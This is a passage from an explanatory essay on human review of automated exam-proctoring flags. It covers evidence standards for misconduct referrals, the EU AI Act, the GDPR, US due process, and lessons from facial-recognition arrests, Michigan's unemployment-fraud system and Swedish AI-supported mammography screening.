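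A better rule would require the instructor to list on the referral form at least one piece of evidence that the most plausible innocent cause of the flag would not explain. In the Wi-Fi example, the instructor would have no such evidence to list.

### Do these rules let cheaters go?

Instructors can reasonably object that rules like these protect careful cheaters. A student who reads from a phone below the camera's view, sends no messages and copies from no classmate may leave no evidence except the downward glances. Instructors also have to find the corroboration, often with little time. At Southern Utah, they have five days after becoming aware of suspected misconduct to notify the student, and five days after meeting with the student to decide the case and send a written decision.

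The case of Roberto Serrano, the professor at Brown, shows why an instructor might find such rules frustrating. He submitted his class's scores to Brown's academic code committee in May 2026, and went public after describing the university's response as inadequate. If he was right that most of the class had used AI on the midterm, a rule requiring evidence against each student could let many of them go unpunished.

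The rule would also protect the honest students in the class, since no one can identify them from the scores. Serrano responded to the suspicious midterm without proving a case against anyone. Before the final, he announced that the midterm would count only if its grade distribution roughly matched the final's. It did not, so he voided the midterm for everyone.

This hurt honest students, who lost a good mark and had to depend mostly on one difficult exam. Serrano lowered the pass mark to 40, but 19 of the 59 students who completed the course still scored below it on the final. A university can avoid some of this harm by changing the exam before anyone takes it. Princeton scheduled 49 take-home finals in spring 2026, down from 168 a year earlier.

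A referral can hurt a student even if the panel clears them, which is a reason not to refer every doubtful case and let the panel decide. In research that Topaz and Bahl cite, students who had faced proceedings for contract cheating (paying or asking someone else to do their work) described the experience as "mess, stress and trauma".

Requiring better evidence need not mean missing many more cheaters. When Duolingo told proctors to look for visible evidence of copying, the proctors rejected far more false alerts and only slightly more genuine ones. Universities can also share the work and allow appeals against decisions to dismiss a case as well as decisions to pursue it. At the University of Arkansas, an instructor who thinks the monitor wrongly dismissed a case can, with the department head's approval, ask the university's integrity board to review it.

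The objection is more serious for licensing exams, because voiding everyone's result is expensive and an unqualified candidate may go on to treat patients. Even for these exams, collecting better evidence is more promising than accepting weaker evidence. A second camera that shows the desk could distinguish a student reading notes from one who is thinking.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" (quoted in Limante, 2026, *AI in Education*). The EU included education because these systems may determine the course of a person's education and career.

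The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this category broadly. It covers software that analyses behaviour live or afterwards, for exams on site and online. The exam must be supervised and count towards a grade or evaluation. Software that checks homework for plagiarism is outside this category, and an ordinary activity log probably is too, since recording that a student left a page does not require AI. The guidelines are a draft and not legally binding, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes.

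Article 14 of the Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The reviewer must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. The reviewer must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on that output, which Article 14 calls automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since the trained participants in Skitka's flight experiments still followed many wrong instructions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify how much evidence a university needs for a referral. It requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on certain biometric identifications, but it does not require this for exam monitoring.

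Article 26 covers institutions that use high-risk systems; the Act calls these institutions deployers. A university would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would struggle to meet that duty if it gave instructors access to the software and left them to work it out, and "support" arguably includes enough time to watch the recordings. The university would also have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell students that it uses the system to help make decisions about them. Under Article 27, public universities would have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

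Universities do not have to comply with these duties yet. In July 2026 the EU published the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the Act's timetable. The delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and these include Articles 14, 26 and 27. As of December 2026, the position for exam monitoring is:

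| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on most emotion recognition in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with small changes in 2026 |
| Human oversight and the other high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |

The dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Transitional rules may give products already on the market longer to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

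The literacy duty is the most relevant to reviewers today. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), organisations that use AI must take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate it. For a university in the EU, that would reasonably include teaching instructors what a flag means and how it can be wrong. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* explains that emotion recognition is banned, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban could affect proctoring products too, since a vendor could not lawfully sell EU universities a tool that flags students because their faces look nervous.

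One example in the European Commission's draft could weaken the protection. A human proctor sees a student looking away or typing oddly and uses an AI system to "confirm or deny" the suspicion. The system reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating, and the proctor may then start a formal investigation. The Commission says this system would be exempt from the high-risk rules because it only improves the result of something a person has already done. The Commission's online guide to the Act, *Education and vocational training*, includes the same example.

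The proctor in this example judges the behaviour before seeing the software's assessment, which is the better order. But the software may be analysing the same glances that made the proctor suspicious, so its report may not be independent evidence. The draft also says that a system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Analysing a student's keystrokes and movements to assess whether they are cheating looks a lot like profiling, so the example may not survive a legal challenge.

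### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to proctoring. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but requires safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

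A failing grade or a suspension could well be significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR. It is less clear whether a decision is "solely" automated when an instructor signs it. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities requires meaningful human involvement, which means the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An instructor who gives a student a zero without opening the recording has technically made the decision but has added little to the software's assessment.

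In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar division of responsibility in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts, and a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving their score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank might be unable to explain it.

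Proctorio describes its product as "incapable of making a decision", an argument much like SCHUFA's. If a university penalised nearly everyone with a High suspicion score, a student could argue that the score was the real decision. That argument would be harder to make if the score only determined which recordings an instructor watched, and the instructor then judged the evidence independently.

The SCHUFA ruling was about credit, so it is uncertain how far it applies to exams. SCHUFA also scored people for other companies, whereas proctoring vendors usually process data on behalf of the university. Either way, the university would be in a better position if it could show that its reviewers often reject the software's suggestions, as Otago's staff did.

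### Public universities in the United States

Public universities in the US must follow the Fourteenth Amendment, which prohibits states from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. In *Dixon v. Alabama State Board of Education* (1961), a federal appeals court ruled that a public college had to give students notice and a chance for a hearing before expelling them for misconduct. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court set minimum requirements for suspensions of up to ten days from public schools. The school must tell the student what it accuses them of and, if they deny it, explain the evidence and let them respond. Longer suspensions and expulsions may require more formal procedures.

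Neither ruling sets a standard for proctoring flags or requires a university to corroborate them. Universities can add their own protections, as Wisconsin does with its higher standard of proof for the most serious penalties. Private universities generally do not have to provide constitutional due process, so their students usually have to rely on state law, contracts and the university's own rules.

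Students may find it difficult to explain evidence they cannot examine. EFF found that accused students could not see their Canvas logs, either on the platform or by asking school officials, even though teachers and administrators could. A student who is told only that the software flagged them cannot point out that their Wi-Fi failed at the time of the flag.

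## What does this case share with human review of automated alerts in other fields?

Police departments, benefit agencies and hospitals also rely on people to check what software flags. These reviewers' mistakes are often easier to identify than an instructor's, because an arrested man may have an alibi and a biopsy can show whether a shadow on an X-ray is cancer.

### Facial recognition and arrests

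Police use facial recognition to compare an image of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photos. The software returns the most similar faces, even though the offender may not be in the database. Many departments therefore treat a match as only a lead. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the legal basis for an arrest.

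In January 2025 the Washington Post investigated whether officers follow such rules. According to the newspaper's own summary in Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, at least 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by the software, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests went against the departments' policies.

Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* reports that the Post's reporters identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, and that 40 of them shared records. Slashdot's *Arrested by AI*, which quotes the investigation, says the Post reviewed documents from 23 departments. About two thirds of those 23 had therefore made at least one unsupported arrest. Nobody knows what share of all arrests based on a match was unsupported, or how many were wrong.

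Some officers did look for more evidence, but the evidence they found was not independent of the match. Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases* quotes the Post on officers who judged for themselves that the faces were the same, or showed the suspect's photo to witnesses. The software had selected that face because it resembled the offender's, so an officer or witness would probably notice the resemblance too. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to photo line-ups that police had tainted in this way. An instructor who rewatches a flagged glance and counts the second viewing as new evidence makes the same mistake.

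In most of the cases the Post found, police had also not gathered basic information such as alibis, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025). A Florida man's lawsuit, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), alleges that police left several facts out of their warrant application, including the poor quality of the image and a number-plate search suggesting that his vehicles were not in the county at the time. His arrest is one of over a dozen known wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). In another case, a grandmother spent about six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months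 after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a similar lawsuit to proceed. Alain Vizcay Osorio had been jailed on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he was not at the bank. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

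According to Osorio's complaint, the detective's department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads. The detective also needed a warrant, so someone else had to approve the arrest. But the judge saw "good reason" to believe that the court would have refused the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. An associate dean who screens misconduct referrals has the same problem if the instructor's report leaves out the innocent explanations.

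### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan let a computer system decide many cases of suspected unemployment fraud without a human reviewer. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the system flagged 53,633 cases, and when the state re-examined some of them, it found that 93 percent of those fraud findings were wrong.

A federal judge then ordered the state to stop collecting money from the people affected until staff had individually reviewed their cases, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The completed review covered 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases that an investigator had originally handled:

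| Original decision | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Involving an investigator may have prevented many errors. However, the agency did not assign cases at random, so investigators may have received stronger cases. The agency also later judged that they had been wrong in nearly half of their cases.

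Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72 percent of reversals to averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging wrongly spreads those wages across all 13 weeks at $500 a week, so the worker appears to have been earning while claiming benefits.

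An investigator who checked only the averaged figure would have reached the same finding as the computer. A weekly breakdown from the employer could show whether the finding was correct, but employers often did not provide one. When they didn't, the agency reversed the finding, so the missing record counted against the state instead of the claimant. A university could adopt the same rule for a recording that doesn't show the student's desk.

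The agency said that in most reversals, the claimants had still received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. It had treated an overpayment as proof of dishonesty, much as an instructor might treat a broken exam rule as proof of cheating.

Hearing from the claimant also mattered. A class action alleged that the system had sent questions to online accounts that claimants never checked, so they could not answer. In the year to September 2016, judges changed the agency's decision in 41 percent of appeals, often after hearing facts the agency did not have. This is not the error rate for all decisions, because people appeal the ones they think are wrong.

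### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening in Sweden provides much better evidence that people can work well with automated alerts. A trial there randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

| | With AI | Without AI |
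|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the data were enough to show that screening with AI was not substantially worse.

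*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the process worked for the first 80,000 women. The software rated each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those rated 10, and one read the rest, which reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. The software also marked suspicious areas on images rated 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the rating from the start but read the images once before seeing the marks.

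A human reader checked even the lowest-rated examinations and could catch cancers that the software had underrated, but an instructor who opens only sessions rated High has no chance to catch cheating in sessions the software rated lower.

The radiologists also rejected many of the strongest alerts. They had instructions to recall every woman in the top 1 percent for further tests unless the alert was an obvious false positive. Of the 490 women in this group, they recalled 189, and 136 of those had cancer.

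Across all ratings, the radiologists recalled 861 women in the AI group, and 244 of them, or 28 percent, had cancer. That is close to the 24 percent in the invented exam example. But a recalled woman gets more tests before anyone diagnoses her, while the flagged student at Broward got a zero in the first email.

All the trial's readings took place at one Swedish centre, with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* cautions that the results may not apply elsewhere. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on the software.

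### What makes human review work

Five differences could explain why review succeeded in Sweden and failed so often in the other two cases. The ratings below are judgments based on the available evidence.

| Condition | Swedish screening | Police face matches | Michigan fraud cases | Instructors' exam review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewers | Strong | Uneven | Absent from computer-only cases | Weak |
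| A test that settles the matter | Strong | Often available but unused | Partial | Weak |
| Feedback on past errors | Strong | Weak | Weak until the state review | Weak |
| Enough time per case | Strong | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| Authority to overrule | Strong | Strong | Absent from computer-only cases | Strong |

**Training.** Of the 16 Swedish radiologists, 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Instructors see far fewer flags and often have to teach themselves the software. Duolingo's proctors, who get weeks of training, would score much better. Training can also become a legal issue. In a wrongful-arrest lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, the police department's liability depends on how it trained its officers (Burt, 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*).

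Tissue samples confirmed which of the recalled Swedish women had cancer. For an exam flag, the nearest equivalent to a tissue sample is a message containing the answers or a clear view of a phone in use, but most flagged glances have neither.

People who review automated alerts do not always find out when they are wrong. Cancers that the Swedish radiologists missed could appear in later diagnoses, so the programme could measure its errors. An instructor who wrongly dismisses a flag will probably never find out. One who wrongly upholds a flag may find out if the student appeals, but the appeal panel may have only the same ambiguous video. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that people may not know that facial recognition led to their arrest, so police face a similar lack of feedback.

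Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, or 72 seconds each. ProctorU estimates that reviewing an exam session takes 3.6 minutes, three times as long. But a radiologist can examine all four still images in a standard mammogram, whereas 3.6 minutes covers only 6 percent of an hour-long recording at normal speed. Many instructors seem to spend even less time, since those in Iowa courses that declined help reviewed only 14 percent of alerts.

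Exam reviewers do best on authority. Instructors can dismiss a flag without anyone's permission, and staff at Otago dismissed nearly all of theirs. The police had this authority too, which suggests that authority helps little if reviewers have no reason to doubt the software.

The Swedish trial did not test these conditions separately. Both groups had the same radiologists and follow-up tests, so the trial measured the effect of adding AI to a system that already worked well. Even in breast screening, older detection software increased false positives, and Lång and colleagues note that its use could not ultimately be justified. Even good reviewers therefore need reasonably accurate alerts.

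### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring a person to check an algorithm can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

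Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. Police in London, for example, believed facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were. Freedom to disagree with the software doesn't guarantee better decisions. Judges in the United States often overrule software that recommends releasing defendants before trial, but many of their changes lead to unnecessary detention, and some treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

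The reviewer's job is also contradictory. Agencies buy software because they expect it to judge better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Coghlan and colleagues make the related point that if proctoring AI is supposed to detect cheating that a careful observer would miss, its users have to place some independent trust in it.

Green's second objection is that the promise of human review makes a flawed system look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use the software.

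Proctoring vendors offer similar reassurance. Duolingo's *Why can't test centers catch cheating effectively?* promises that AI flags and human review together provide "test security without false accusations", but Duolingo's proctors accepted many of the false alerts in the planted-alert experiment.

Green wants agencies to justify each system in writing before using it, with evidence that staff can oversee it effectively, and then get public approval. A university that followed this approach would have to test its reviewers before buying proctoring software. It would also need evidence that the software detects cheating. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) notes that there is little peer-reviewed evidence of this for remote proctoring.

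### Replies to Green

The same experiment is also direct evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee software, because clearer guidelines raised the share of false alerts that proctors rejected from 50 to 71 percent. Green accepts that better procedures could help and calls the limit of human oversight an open empirical question.

Green also argues that if people must often overrule software, its owner should improve it or stop using it. The Swedish results suggest an exception. Radiologists did not recall 61 percent of the women with the strongest alerts, yet the programme found more cancers. Alerts can often be wrong and still be useful if they only prompt a closer look that takes little effort and harms nobody. This reasoning supports a proctoring flag that leads an instructor to open a recording, but not one that leads straight to a penalty.

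In Michigan, fraud findings in cases that reached an investigator were reversed much less often than those the computer made alone, so removing people was no improvement. But a later review still reversed 44 percent of the findings in cases that reached an investigator, so having investigators was not a reliable safeguard.

Removing the software might not make exam review fairer, because Belzak and colleagues found tentative evidence that AI signals may reduce proctors' nationality bias.

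More recent research suggests that the benefit depends on the task and on how people and software divide it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software points to something the doctor can examine. A flag for a visible phone resembles these tasks, unlike a flag for looking away, where the reviewer can see the movement but not the reason for it.

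Keeping the reviewer's judgment separate from the software's can help. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. The software could still send a case to a joint meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it, and this arrangement outperformed conventional reading. In proctoring, reviewers could judge a sample of sessions without seeing the flags, and a colleague could then examine any that only the software had rated High.

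But a person working with software does not always outperform the better of the two alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, also from 2026, tested Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms. The software alone detected 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3 percent of women without cancer, while the reader cleared 95.2 percent. A reader who often overruled the software could easily have missed more cancers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had similarly found that seeing AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average.

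The Google software also needed a new alert threshold when hospitals tried it on current patients, because the cases differed from those in the earlier test. Similarly, proctoring settings that worked in one course are likely to flag too many or too few students in another.

Proctorio's ranking in the small Twente experiment was about as good as picking at random, so there is little reason to expect proctoring software on its own to outperform people.

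### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that an exam often leaves no evidence to show later whether a student was honest or read from notes and threw them away. By contrast, a missed tumour usually grows until someone diagnoses it, and Osorio could show that he was elsewhere. An audit with planted flags can measure how accurate reviewers are, but it can't show whether a real student cheated.

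Unlike tumours, cheaters also try to avoid detection. Software that performs well this year may do worse once students learn what it flags, so a university would have to keep testing it.

The harm from a false alarm also differs. In Swedish cancer screening, 72 percent of recalled women don't have cancer. That rate can be acceptable because a missed cancer can be fatal and further tests clear the women who don't have it. Those tests can still be frightening, but the women aren't accused of anything. An integrity office could not defend penalising students if 72 percent of them were innocent.

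Finally, an exam reviewer may also be the student's teacher and grader. Knowing the student can help a teacher explain a flag, but the teacher may also want to protect their relationship, and can often lower the grade before anyone else sees the evidence. In Sweden, by contrast, laboratory reports determined whether the radiologists had been right.
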